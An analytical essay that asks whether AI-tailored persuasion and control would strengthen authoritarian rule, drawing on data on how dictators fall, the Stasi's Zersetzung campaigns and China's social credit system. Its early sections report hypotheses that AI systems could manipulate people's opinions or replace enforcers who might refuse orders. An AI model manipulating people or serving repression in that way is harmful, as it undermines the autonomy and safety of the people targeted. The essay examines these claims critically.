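# Individually Tailored Persuasion and Control as a Threat from AI-Enabled Authoritarian Rule

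## The threat and how authoritarian governments lose power

An authoritarian government, or autocracy, is one whose rulers do not have to win fair and competitive elections to stay in office. Such governments have always tried to identify and deal with disloyal people, mostly by crude means such as informers, censorship, uniform propaganda and prison. Since the late 2010s, some writers have argued that artificial intelligence could let these governments treat each citizen differently. A government would hold a *per-citizen model*, a record or program that predicts what a particular person believes or will do, and how that person would respond to a given message or penalty. It would then fit its messages, warnings, rewards and penalties to each person, which is called *tailoring* or personalisation.

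Many governments might want to use AI to tailor persuasion and control to each person. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, counted 92 autocracies in its 2026 report and judged that many of them were becoming more repressive, according to Fortune (2026). Whether AI would give them a new kind of control or a cheaper version of the old kind depends partly on how well the technology can persuade and control individuals, and partly on how authoritarian governments lose power.

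### The fear and its history

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, notes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that some people already form romantic attachments to chatbots and some develop delusions in conversation with them. He reasons that much more capable systems, present in people's daily lives for months or years, could persuade many people, perhaps most, to adopt any ideology the systems' operator chose. He compares this with the worry that China might use TikTok for propaganda, and thinks an AI agent that knew its user for years and used that knowledge to "shape all of your opinions" would be dramatically more powerful. A ruler with such a tool could keep people loyal under repression that would drive most populations to revolt.

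Amodei also claims that an AI that could read all of a country's communications might list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never reveal it in what they say or do. He adds that autocracies today need *enforcers* (the police, soldiers, officials and informants who carry out a regime's orders), and that there are some orders many enforcers will refuse but machines such as autonomous weapons would not.

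All of this depends on what Amodei calls powerful AI: a system more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running in millions of copies. He says he is not certain of the outcome, and he cites no experiment on political persuasion. He starts from the fact that some people fall in love with chatbots, which is weak evidence for so large a claim because most of them went looking for a chatbot's company. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports the AI researcher Yann LeCun's charge that Anthropic exaggerates risks to win regulation that would hurt its competitors. Even if true, that charge has no bearing on whether a machine could do what Amodei describes.

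The idea predates current chatbots. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) imagined North Koreans wearing a bracelet that tracks blood pressure and brain activity. Anyone whose readings showed anger at a picture of Kim Jong Un could be in a labour camp the next day. Harari also foresaw bots that press our emotional buttons "better than our mother does", and he argued that dictators in particular should gain from the technology. In the twentieth century, gathering all information in one place was inefficient because nobody could process it. Machine learning improves with more data, so centralizing information might become an advantage.

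The bracelet Harari imagines would produce *false positives*, meaning it would flag harmless people as threats. Blood pressure rises with fear as well as anger, and a North Korean looking at that portrait under observation has good reason to be afraid. Harari also describes a real false positive. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning". Facebook's software mistranslated the caption as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him.

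By 2023 attention had moved to conversation. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, pointed to Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its conversations averaged 23 turns, against nine for text messages between humans. They imagined a user watching a political debate and then chatting about it with a virtual partner, which gently casts doubt on one of the candidates. They also worried that AI could persuade people faster than a movement that spreads from person to person, because it could work on millions at once. Their evidence that persuasion works best when it is personal is weaker. They cite figures showing that 76% of customers dislike recommendations that are not personalised, but these figures don't show that personalised messages change political beliefs.

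### Three uses of a per-citizen model

These accounts tend to treat three different things that a per-citizen model could do as one. Suppose a schoolteacher thinks her government is corrupt but has never said so outside her home.

The government could use the model to *reveal what she thinks*. It might infer her opinion from what she reads, whom she calls and which patriotic posts she doesn't share. It could do this without sending her a message or changing anything about her.

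It could try to *change what she thinks*. Over two years, an assistant she uses every evening to plan lessons might persuade her that only a few local officials are corrupt and that the leadership is removing them.

Or it could *change what she does, regardless of what she thinks*. On the morning of a march, she gets a text message that mentions her daughter's university application. She stays home, though her opinion of the government is, if anything, lower than before.

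Predicting people's opinions, changing them, and controlling what people do are different abilities, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A program might predict opinions very well without offering a way to change them, and a government that cannot change anyone's mind may still be able to stop people from gathering to protest.

Burtell and Woodside use "persuasion" for any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether intended or not. In a narrower and more useful sense, *persuasion* gives people reasons or information that they can examine and reject. *Manipulation* bypasses their judgement, for instance by lying, concealing who is speaking, or exploiting a private grief. *Coercion* leaves their judgement intact but changes the consequences of acting on it, so that obedience becomes the sensible choice. These categories can overlap, since a true warning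 that police will photograph everyone at a march is both information and a threat.

Dictators have used all of these in varying mixtures. An essay from Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, calls the typical twentieth-century autocrat a "dictator of fear" and contrasts fear with "spin". A ruler could use tailoring for either, by threatening what each person could not bear to lose or telling each person what they would believe.

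### How dictators and their regimes fall

Whether any of this would keep a ruler in power depends on what removes rulers. Most are not overthrown by a crowd in the capital's main square, though that is the popular image. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik collected data on every authoritarian leader who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections and regular successions. He could establish how 303 of them were removed.

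| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Departure under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

"Coup" here means the forced removal of a leader by any insider, military or civilian, such as Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Svolik concludes that a dictator has two separate problems: holding down the majority he excludes from power (*authoritarian control*) and keeping his own allies from overthrowing him (*authoritarian power-sharing*).

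A system that persuades or frightens millions of ordinary citizens addresses the first problem, which accounts for about a fifth of these departures. That greatly reduces the threat but doesn't eliminate it. Modeling every general and minister would be a far smaller project than modeling every citizen, and a nervous ruler might well start there. The outcome of an uprising also depends on whether the security forces obey. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city, but the crowd turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and he and his wife were executed after a summary military trial.

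A regime can also outlast its leader. When assassins killed Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the same group went on ruling. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) therefore defines a regime by the basic rules, formal and informal, that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. It identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before their ouster, and regimes lasted about twice as long.

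How long a regime lasts depends heavily on its type. Geddes and colleagues put the chance of collapse in any one year at about 13% for military regimes and 2% for monarchies. At constant rates, half of all military regimes would collapse within five years, and half of all monarchies within about 34. What happens to rulers after they lose power also depends on the type of regime. Of the rulers they call personalist, who personally control policy and appointments, 69% were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing power, compared with 37% in dominant-party regimes. Personalist rulers have the most to fear from losing office, and so perhaps the strongest motive to buy any tool that promises to prevent it.

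Svolik's count stops in 2008. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, extended his data to 2012 and counted all departures, including elections and deaths in office. Military coups fell from almost half of these departures in the 1960s and 1970s to less than a tenth in the last decade of the data. The share caused by revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%. Revolts matter more than their number suggests, because democracy followed 45% of successful revolts and only 10% of successful coups.

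A count of regimes shows the same shift. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, a 2020 essay by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, reports that coups ended roughly a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests about 16%. Of the 44 that fell between 2000 and 2017, protests brought down ten, or 23%. Elections ended another 19, many of them after mass protest campaigns. The problem of control, which a per-citizen model would affect most directly, has therefore become a larger part of a dictator's worries.

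Kendall-Taylor and colleagues go further, arguing that digital tools already prolong autocracy. The typical dictatorship lasted around ten years before 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. The regimes that survived from 2000 to 2017 also used more digital repression, on average, than those that collapsed. Both facts could be true even if technology had little effect. Rich and well-organised states can afford better surveillance, and would tend to last longer even without it. The mix of regimes has also changed. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but have since fallen to under 10%. Military regimes collapse fastest, so their decline alone would raise the average lifespan of autocracies.

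### Why fear misleads the ruler as well as the rebels

Revolts are rare partly because people conceal what they think. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) called this *preference falsification*, which means publicly expressing a loyalty or opinion that one does not privately hold, usually out of fear. In his model, each person weighs reputation and integrity when choosing which side to support in public. Reputation covers the rewards and punishments for being known as a supporter, which grow more favourable as that side gains followers. Integrity matters because people feel discomfort when they profess what they do not believe. They do not weigh the merits of a revolution, because one person's stance has almost no effect on whether it happens.

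A man who detests the regime will therefore cheer for it as long as the opposition looks tiny. He will change sides once he expects that enough others have, and those who detest the regime most will change first. Each defection makes the opposition look bigger, which may be enough to bring out the next person. This chain of defections is a *protest cascade*. It can stall after the first few people if everyone else needs to see a larger opposition before joining. From outside, a country on the edge of a cascade looks the same as a calm one.

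Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. This surprise fits Kuran's theory but doesn't prove it, since everyone would also be surprised if an army suddenly stopped supporting a regime. But it does rule out the idea that a well-informed observer could simply have seen how many Iranians wanted the Shah gone.

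A dictator, like everyone else, cannot tell whether people adore him or only act as if they do. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this problem in a chapter called *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), where he writes that dictators can command almost anything except "the minds of their subjects". His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities began sending him all their prizes for it, and Nero decided that only the Greeks knew how to listen. The more a ruler frightens people, the less he learns about what they think, and the more reason he has to feel insecure. Wintrobe (2001) concludes that repression alone is not enough to keep a dictator in power.

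That consequence is open to dispute, because a large repressive apparatus also makes it easier to crush a revolt. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, put both effects into one model. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both start with the same estimate *p* that he is popular, and both then observe the public mood. If he is popular, the public always shows support. If he is unpopular, it shows support anyway with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression. After seeing a cheering crowd, both sides should put the chance that he is popular at

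*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

Suppose *p* is 40%. The cheering raises the estimate to 87% in a mild regime where *q* is 10%, but only to 43% in a harsh one where *q* is 90%, so the harsh regime's ruler learns almost nothing from it.

The ruler must then decide whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising always saves him but has a downside, which is smaller the more repressive the regime already is. In a mild regime, the opposition believes the cheering and stays at home. In a very harsh one, nobody believes it, but mobilising has so little downside that the ruler does it whether he needs to or not. In between, provided he was unlikely to be popular to begin with, the ruler gambles that the applause is sincere, as Ceaușescu did before he was overthrown, and the opposition gambles that it is not.

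A program that really revealed each citizen's hidden opinions would remove the gamble. By the logic of this model, it would be most useful to a moderately repressive ruler. A very repressive one would only avoid some unnecessary mobilisation, which is a small burden for him anyway. But the program has to learn from what people say and do, which frightened people falsify. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues themselves observe that citizens who assume they are under surveillance change their behaviour. For example, a schoolteacher who suspects that her AI assistant reports on her will lie to it as well.

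### A test for a new kind of control

Regimes have long watched, persuaded and threatened individuals, so the mere presence of AI in one of these jobs settles little. Control is new in kind, and not merely cheaper, if the system does at least one of the following:

- (a) it reads private belief that people hide;
- (b) it moves a person further than an untailored effort would;
- (c) it removes the need for human enforcers.

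Condition (a) requires a system to correctly identify what a person has hidden from the people around him, without flagging so many harmless people that the list becomes useless. Collecting a great deal of data is not enough. A file showing that a man attended a banned church, for example, records something a neighbour could have reported.

Testing condition (b) requires comparing a tailored message with an equally good untailored one, because an AI that changes people's minds may have made a good argument that would have worked on anybody. The extra persuasion that comes from tailoring is called the *personalisation effect*. Threats need the same comparison. To meet the condition, the text about the daughter's university place has to keep the teacher at home when a standard warning of a fine would not have.

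Condition (c) is met only when a refusal by enforcers, like the Romanian army's, could no longer bring the government down. A camera that issues fines replaces some policemen, but someone still has to arrest people who refuse to pay. A regime that needs fewer enforcers still depends on the obedience of those who remain.

A system that fell short of all three could still be harmful, because cost alone can determine whether a government can run a police state. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues report that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens, while Iraq under Saddam Hussein had one security agent or informant for every 5,090 people and Chad under Hissène Habré had one for every 10,000. Software that gave a government like Habré's the reach of East Germany's would transform life in Chad, even if it did only what the East German secret police had already done without it.

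## East Germany: psychological disruption planned person by person

In the 1970s and 1980s, officers of the Ministry for State Security (Stasi), East Germany's secret police, studied selected opponents individually and arranged private misfortunes tailored to each of them. They called the method *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition". They did all of this manually, and the surviving files record how the method worked and how many people it took.

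In its first decades, the Stasi mostly arrested people. LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), an overview from Brandenburg's state commissioner for the dictatorship's legacy, attributes the later shift away from arrests to East Germany's search for international recognition. After a 1972 treaty with West Germany, the country joined the United Nations and signed the Helsinki agreement, which committed it to respecting human rights. Foreign embassies and press offices opened in East Berlin. The ruling party still wanted to suppress dissent, but now wanted to keep foreigners from seeing it.

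Arrests could now backfire. In December 1983 the Stasi arrested Ulrike Poppe and Bärbel Bohley, two members of the group Women for Peace. The arrests drew protests inside and outside the country, according to the dissidenten.eu biography *Ulrike Poppe*, and the Stasi released both women after six weeks.

### Directive 1/76

In 1976, Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, set the rules for Zersetzung in Directive 1/76. Its opening part, translated into English as Mielke (1976), *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of "Operational Cases"*, tells officers to establish "who is who?" in the areas they watch and to stop hostile acts before they happen.

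An officer first opened an "operational case", usually because he suspected a political offence. He then asked about the suspect's family, friends and colleagues, and wrote a plan of measures. The section on Zersetzung, which the online archive Stasi-Mediathek reproduces, recommends the method especially where officers have proof of a crime but a trial would be politically inconvenient. Officers had to choose measures that suited the target's "individuality" and the weak points they had found.

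The directive lists forms of Zersetzung that had proved effective. One was to ruin a person's reputation by combining true, checkable facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to disprove. Another was to organise failures at work and in social life until the person lost confidence. Within groups, officers tried to create envy and mutual suspicion. A department head had to approve each plan, and plans against groups or prominent people went to the minister or his deputy.

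Most of these measures targeted what people did, regardless of what they believed. The directive's stated purpose was to splinter, paralyse and isolate opponents so that they could not act. The directive also told officers to try to talk some people out of their hostile views, but only where they saw an opportunity.

The Stasi taught "operational psychology" at its own college. A thesis written there, Pechmann (1986), warns that there is no recipe for Zersetzung, because each measure depends on the situation and the target's personality. For example, Pechmann notes that a spouse's affair might matter enormously to one target and be part of normal life for another.

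### The pastor in Pankow

In October 1981 a peace circle began to meet in a parish church in Pankow, a district of Berlin. A pastor in the parish and her husband led it. The circle soon grew from about 15 members to between 35 and 40, and one of its events drew 350 people in May 1983, according to the Stasi's closing report on the case, Stasi-Mediathek's *Abschlußbericht zum OV "Virus"*. The Stasi had opened the case, code-named "Virus", in September 1982.

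Stasi-Mediathek's *Plan zur Zersetzung zum OV "Virus"* dates from August 1983. One of its typed aims is to make a couple "harmless", which someone has corrected by hand to "ineffective". The plan assigns each task an officer and a deadline.

In the first part of the plan, the Stasi would send 25 to 30 of its own students to the circle's meetings to argue with the members and put them on the defensive. The students would go in six teams, with leaders and cover stories, and write a report after each visit. According to LAkD, the main purpose was to make the evenings so unattractive that people looking for an open, critical conversation would stop coming.

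The second part targeted the pastor's marriage and her standing in the parish. An informant would tell her husband, "man to man", about an alleged affair. Another informant, posing as a Jehovah's Witness, would visit parishioners, most of them elderly, call the pastor an adulteress and talk about the peace circle's loose living. He would bring photographs. This was meant to shock parishioners into complaining to the church authorities, who would then have to act.

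The Stasi circulated faked photographs that portrayed her partner as a deceived husband, which unsettled the parish. After four weeks the pastor reported the matter to the police. The Stasi then told the police to question her friends, her relatives and even strangers, so that the investigation would spread the rumour. When she tried to withdraw her complaint, the police refused. They dropped the case months later without result.

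The plan was closely tailored to the pastor. An accusation of adultery could make parishioners stop trusting their pastor, and the elderly ones were the most likely to take offence, whereas an arrest might have made her a martyr. But we can't tell from this case how much the tailoring added, because nobody tried a cruder method on a similar pastor in a similar parish. The police interrogations would have damaged most people's reputations, whatever the rumour was about.

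The circle almost stopped working for a time, and the Stasi wrote its closing report in May 1988. In autumn 1989 the most active members reappeared in other opposition movements.

### How many people it took

In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and, by Stasi-Mediathek's count, 189,000 informants, in a country of about 16.7 million people. *The Stasi Files Unveiled* counts 174,000 informants and estimates that about 10% left each year, so the Stasi had to recruit some 17,000 annually to keep the number steady.

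Far fewer people were targets. The historian Mike Dennis estimates that the Stasi had 4,500 to 5,000 operational cases a year between 1985 and 1988. Many of these never involved Zersetzung, and some covered several people. In 2007 the commissioner for Stasi records in Saxony estimated that Zersetzung had lastingly harmed about 5,000 people, or one East German in 3,300. Many more may have suffered milder harassment without learning its source.

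In autumn 1989, Main Department XX, the headquarters unit responsible for churches, culture and the opposition, had 461 staff and just over 1,500 informants. It was working on 31 operational cases and 59 "person checks", a lighter form of investigation that often came before a full case. That comes to about five full-time staff and 17 informants for each open file, which is a rough estimate of the labour per target.

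The estimate of five staff per file includes time the department spent on a general watch over churches and the media, but it leaves out the separate units that opened letters and tapped telephones. Even a large error would not change the conclusion. At five staff per file, covering 1% of the population would have taken more than 800,000 full-time employees, about nine times as many as the whole Stasi had. The Pankow plan called for nearly as many students as the peace circle had members.

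Keeping a record on a person took the Stasi a tiny fraction of the work needed to wreck that person's marriage. By November 1989 its central computer database held records on 1.32 million people, equivalent to about 8% of the population. Although thousands of other people collected the information, the unit that ran the database had around 200 posts.

The Soviet secret police, the KGB, used a method called *prophylaxis* that took less work. Its officers summoned someone who had, for example, told political jokes or met foreigners, told him they knew about it, and warned him what would happen if he continued. One conversation might be enough, and the KGB gave tens of thousands of people such warnings in the early 1970s. Unlike Zersetzung, which worked best when the victim did not know who was behind his troubles, prophylaxis depended on his knowing who was threatening him. The text message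 about a daughter's university application, in the earlier example of the schoolteacher, is a warning of this kind.

### Whether it worked

Zersetzung could do lasting damage when it stayed secret. In November 1976 the Stasi arrested several members of a circle in Jena but deliberately left another member, Siegfried Reiprich, free. It spread hints that he was an informer, and interrogators told the prisoners that he had testified against them. Some of the prisoners kept accusing him after the state deported them to the West. LAkD reports that the suspicion fully disappeared only when the Stasi files became public.

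The disruption could also fail badly. Strangers, many of them angry, began to turn up at the home of the dissident Wolfgang Templin because someone had answered their small ads in his name. He asked each visitor for the card he had supposedly written, and the growing pile made it easier to convince the next visitor that something odd was going on. Then he received notice of a delivery of live chicks, and detectives came to ask about the scale of his business. Templin went to the West German magazine *Der Spiegel*, and after it published the story the Stasi gave up.

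Persistence did not guarantee success either. The Stasi's case against Ulrike Poppe and her then husband Gerd ran from 1976 to 1989 and filled 30 volumes, according to dissidenten.eu's *Gerd Poppe*. Ulrike still helped found a human rights group in 1985, and in 1989–90 she sat at the Round Table, where the opposition negotiated with the old parties.

The famous cases probably make the method look less effective than it was. Poppe and Templin are well known because they carried on. Someone who left a peace circle in 1984 to save a marriage, and never found out that the Stasi was behind the trouble in it, would not be among the famous cases.

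There is statistical evidence on the Stasi's surveillance as a whole, but not on Zersetzung alone. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places would mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informants to places that were already discontented or poor. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, address this by comparing areas on either side of internal administrative borders, which should be alike in most respects except how densely the Stasi spied on them. They also use an instrumental variable, a statistical technique, to isolate the differences in spying that arose from how the Stasi organised itself rather than from local conditions.

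They find that people in areas with more spies trusted each other and public institutions less, long after German reunification in 1990. An earlier version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2016), also reports less social activity, lower self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away through the 1990s and 2000s. The border comparison makes it hard to attribute these results merely to differences between rich and poor regions, although neighbouring areas could still have differed in ways the data do not capture.

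This kind of distrust might help a dictator, since people who don't trust their neighbours are harder to organise. But the study measures life after the dictatorship ended, so it cannot show whether the spying prolonged the regime. It does suggest that the spying had a large economic cost, which the regime would also have borne.

### Why the files did not save the regime

On 1 June 1989 the Stasi told the party leadership that some 2,500 people were active in about 160 opposition groups. It counted 60 of these people as the hard core. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

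One explanation for the regime's fall in 1989 is that the Soviet Union withdrew its support. Soviet tanks had crushed the East German uprising of 17 June 1953. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that he would not rescue allied governments by force, and the Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks. The regime fell even though its secret police was far larger than when it survived the 1953 uprising, which is strong evidence that the Stasi's files had never been what kept the regime in power.

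But East Germany had its own soldiers and armed police. China's government had used its army against protesters that June, and the East German parliament had publicly backed it. In Leipzig on 9 October, police, soldiers and factory militias stood ready. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm, the leaders in Berlin gave no clear order to attack, and the local commanders let the march go by. A second explanation is that too few people in authority were willing to order a massacre. The two explanations fit together, since an official who ordered one could no longer count on Moscow to protect him.

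The Stasi reported on popular anger over shortages and travel restrictions, although other accounts emphasise failures of information. After his fall, Honecker said he had paid the reports little attention because he could read the same things in the Western press. A better understanding of public anger would have helped him only if he had been willing to act on it, and the obvious remedy was the reform he had refused for years.

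The Stasi also failed to see how fast events would move. On 31 August Mielke asked his regional commanders whether another 17 June was about to break out. The colonel from Gera assured him that it was not, and that the Stasi was there to prevent one. After the Wall fell, the Allensbach polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. Preference falsification would produce this kind of surprise. Whether a Leipzig shop assistant would march on 9 October depended partly on how many people had marched the Monday before, which no file compiled on her that spring could have included.

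The loss of Soviet backing probably mattered most, because it changed what every official could expect. The cascade better explains why the collapse took weeks rather than years.

### What AI would make cheaper

Much of the labour in the Pankow case was office work. Officers read reports, looked for weak points, wrote a plan, invented cover stories and faked photographs. Current AI systems can do most of this in minutes. If the peace circle met online, a government could replace the six teams of students with automated accounts. It could also send KGB-style warnings to thousands of people at once, each mentioning something true about the recipient.

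Other parts depended on the state's hold over people and institutions. Police had to interrogate the pastor's friends. In other cases, employers had to block careers and agents enter flats. The informant who spoke to the husband "man to man" needed his trust. A chatbot might win such trust from some people, but a rumour from a friend of many years would be harder to imitate.

Zersetzung would also become harder to hide as it spread. Templin worked out what was happening once he had enough cards in his hand. If a government forged evidence of affairs against a million people, most citizens would soon hear of it, and a compromising photograph would be much less convincing. The regime might still gain from the general suspicion, but it could no longer make each victim believe that their misfortune was private.

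The effort each operation took was also not what stopped the Stasi from saving the regime. Each year it had more operational cases than the number of opposition activists it counted, although many of those cases concerned other matters. If software had let the same staff handle ten times as many, they would have had at most 50,000 cases, fewer than the number of people who marched in Leipzig on a single evening. Most of the marchers had given the Stasi no reason to open a case. To stop them, it would have needed to frighten or persuade people who had never shown any sign of opposition, all within weeks. If that failed, the regime would still have needed soldiers willing to shoot, unless machines could replace them.

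## China's social credit system and health codes

China's social credit system is a loose collection of government records, blacklists and rewards. Most of it concerns companies, and the part that affects individuals most concerns unpaid court debts. There is no single national score for each citizen, although many people outside China believe that an AI watches everyone, calculates such a score, and uses it to decide who may travel, borrow or get a good job. A system like that would automate work for which the Stasi needed an officer to think about each target.

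### What the system consists of

In 2013 the Communist Party's Central Committee promised, in one line of a long decision, a system to "commend honesty and punish dishonesty" (China Leadership Monitor). The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the full programme in its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), which covered government, business, social behaviour and the courts (China Daily, 2014). Officials would file records under each person's identity card number, or each organisation's registration number, so that departments could share them. The State Council promised laws, records covering all of society, and matching rewards and punishments by 2020.

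The Chinese word for credit, *xinyong*, also means trustworthiness, and the planners wanted to address a broad problem. *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre, mentions broken contracts, safety scandals, pollution and corruption as reasons the idea appealed to people.

Most of the system the government then built consists of company records. In 2026 the tax authorities graded 54.669 million businesses on a five-step scale from A to D, according to People's Daily (2026), and a low grade can make it harder to raise money. Regulators also keep blacklists for their own industries. Interesse, in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*, reports that these are growing in real estate, internet services, human resources and energy. A blacklisted firm can lose government funds,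 tax incentives and the right to issue securities. *Redlists* give privileges to people and firms with good records.

The central bank runs a separate database of loans and repayments, much as credit bureaus do elsewhere. It covered 810 million people in November 2025, according to a press conference transcript on Webull. China Justice Observer, a legal website, describes several such platforms that run independently of each other.

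The idea of a personal score comes partly from local schemes, which 43 city governments had tried by 2018. Rongcheng, on the coast of Shandong province, started each adult with 1,000 points. Residents lost points for traffic offences and gained them for volunteering, and a high grade brought benefits such as cheaper heating. Officials decided in advance how many points each act was worth, so the scheme didn't need software to make predictions. Sesame Credit, a commercial score that an affiliate of the internet company Alibaba offered its customers, added to the confusion about personal scores.

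According to SCCEI, most of the city schemes only shared data between departments and made little use of advanced algorithms. It suggests that rivalry between agencies, poor data, privacy laws and resistance from citizens held back a national version. But at least ten local governments put their schemes to political use by writing penalties for protesters and petitioners (people who take complaints to higher authorities) into the rules. These penalties applied only to what people did, so citizens who hated the party but kept quiet would not have lost points.

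### Law and policy in 2025 and 2026

On 31 March 2025 the party and the State Council issued 23 measures that made the system more uniform, including common rules for the whole country. The measures cover individuals, companies and government departments. Beijing Review notes that they call for using blockchain and other advanced technologies to manage credit records. Blockchain makes records hard to alter but does not itself reveal what people believe.

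In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, published a catalogue of 13 kinds of information for public credit records and a national list of 14 penalties, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026). The law firm CMS reports that new rules on removing bad records took effect the same month. The State Council also announced a common framework for judging companies' credit. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) presents it as a way to help small firms borrow.

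Some of the changes are lenient. Under the People's Bank of China's *中国人民银行关于实施一次性信用修复政策有关安排的通知* (2025), a notice on repairing credit records, the central bank stopped displaying overdue personal debts from 2020 to 2025 of up to 10,000 yuan each, if the borrower repaid them by the end of March 2026.

China still has no national social credit law. The *Social Credit System Development Law* page on NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), listed the bill as not yet enacted in January 2026. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), omits the bill from its 15 bills under continuing review, its 19 due for a first reading, and its longer group in preparation.

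A government that wanted a secret model of each citizen's loyalty would probably not build it from a published catalogue. But it could build one in another system, and China's police have separate systems that flag people as risks.

### One blacklisting, step by step

The Supreme People's Court, China's top court, runs the blacklist that matters most to individuals. Suppose a judge orders a builder to pay a supplier 200,000 yuan, and the builder doesn't.

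A court can put the builder on the list only if he has failed to pay and it also finds one of six kinds of dishonest conduct, which China Justice Observer sets out. They include refusing to pay when he could, and obstructing the court with forged evidence, violence or threats. The judge therefore has to find out what the builder owns and may have to infer his intentions, for instance from his recent transfer of a car to a cousin. Inferring his intentions is the closest the process comes to examining his thoughts, and his opinion of the government is irrelevant to it.

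The court then publishes his name and part of his identity card number online. A few months after the list began, it had 55,920 names, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's high court orders blanket ban to deny debt defaulters jobs*. GMT8 Press' *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement* reports that the courts added 2.457 million in 2024. The courts do not list debtors who have nothing to pay with, and can give a grace period to those who seem willing and able to recover, according to the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), its annual report to the legislature.

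The next step is *joint punishment*, in which other bodies impose penalties on the court's behalf. The national railway company and six government departments joined early. Xinhua (2016) reported that rules from 2016 added restrictions on leaving the country and issuing shares. The builder can no longer buy air tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods. The ticket office needs only his identity number and an up-to-date list to refuse him.

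Some debtors get around the ban. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a man surnamed Gu, from Jiangsu province, who bought air and rail tickets despite the ban and took 25 trips abroad. His bank account was frozen, so he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers. The court eventually convicted him of a crime. Gu was on the social credit system's best-known blacklist, so his trips abroad suggest that the system monitors people much less closely than is popularly believed.

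Once the builder pays, the court should take him off the list within three days. In 2024, 2.821 million debtors came off the list, which shrank for the first time in a decade.

None of these steps requires a model of each citizen. The courts assume that people in general dislike shame and like to travel, and they punish everyone on the list in much the same way, so a ban on flying hurts a salesman who flies every week far more than a farmer who has never flown. A tailored system would work out what each debtor would most hate to lose and take that. Judges make some adjustments by hand. A court in Anhui province let a food company keep trading because it seemed able to recover, and the company repaid its 9 million yuan on time.

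### Whether it changes what people do

Official figures suggest more people are obeying court judgments. Losing parties complied voluntarily with 45% of judgments in 2015 and 57% in 2017, according to China Services Info's *Top court vows more pressure on defaulters*. The rate rose by 2.7 percentage points in 2025, the Supreme People's Court reports. Shao Changmao, a senior enforcement official at the court, called the shrinking blacklist a "positive signal" that enforcement and the credit system were working.

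These figures can't show how much of the change is due to the blacklist, because the courts were also using other methods, such as tracing hidden assets and prosecuting people who defied them, 4,461 of whom were convicted in 2025. The size of the list is an even weaker guide. Since 2024 the top court has pressed judges to separate debtors who won't pay from those who can't, and leaving off debtors who can't pay shortens the list without any debts being paid. A convincing test would compare how often similar debtors on and off the list paid.

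The list quite plausibly gets many debtors to pay. A businessman who needs to fly to his customers has a strong reason to settle a small debt. But the list would then be working as an ordinary penalty that a computer makes harder to evade.

### What Chinese citizens think of it

Most Chinese survey respondents approve of the social credit system. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, surveyed people across several regions and found high approval, strongest among wealthier, better-educated and urban residents. *What do young Chinese think about social credit?* (2020), from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, calls Kostka's survey the first on the topic. SCCEI puts support in Chinese opinion surveys at almost 80%.

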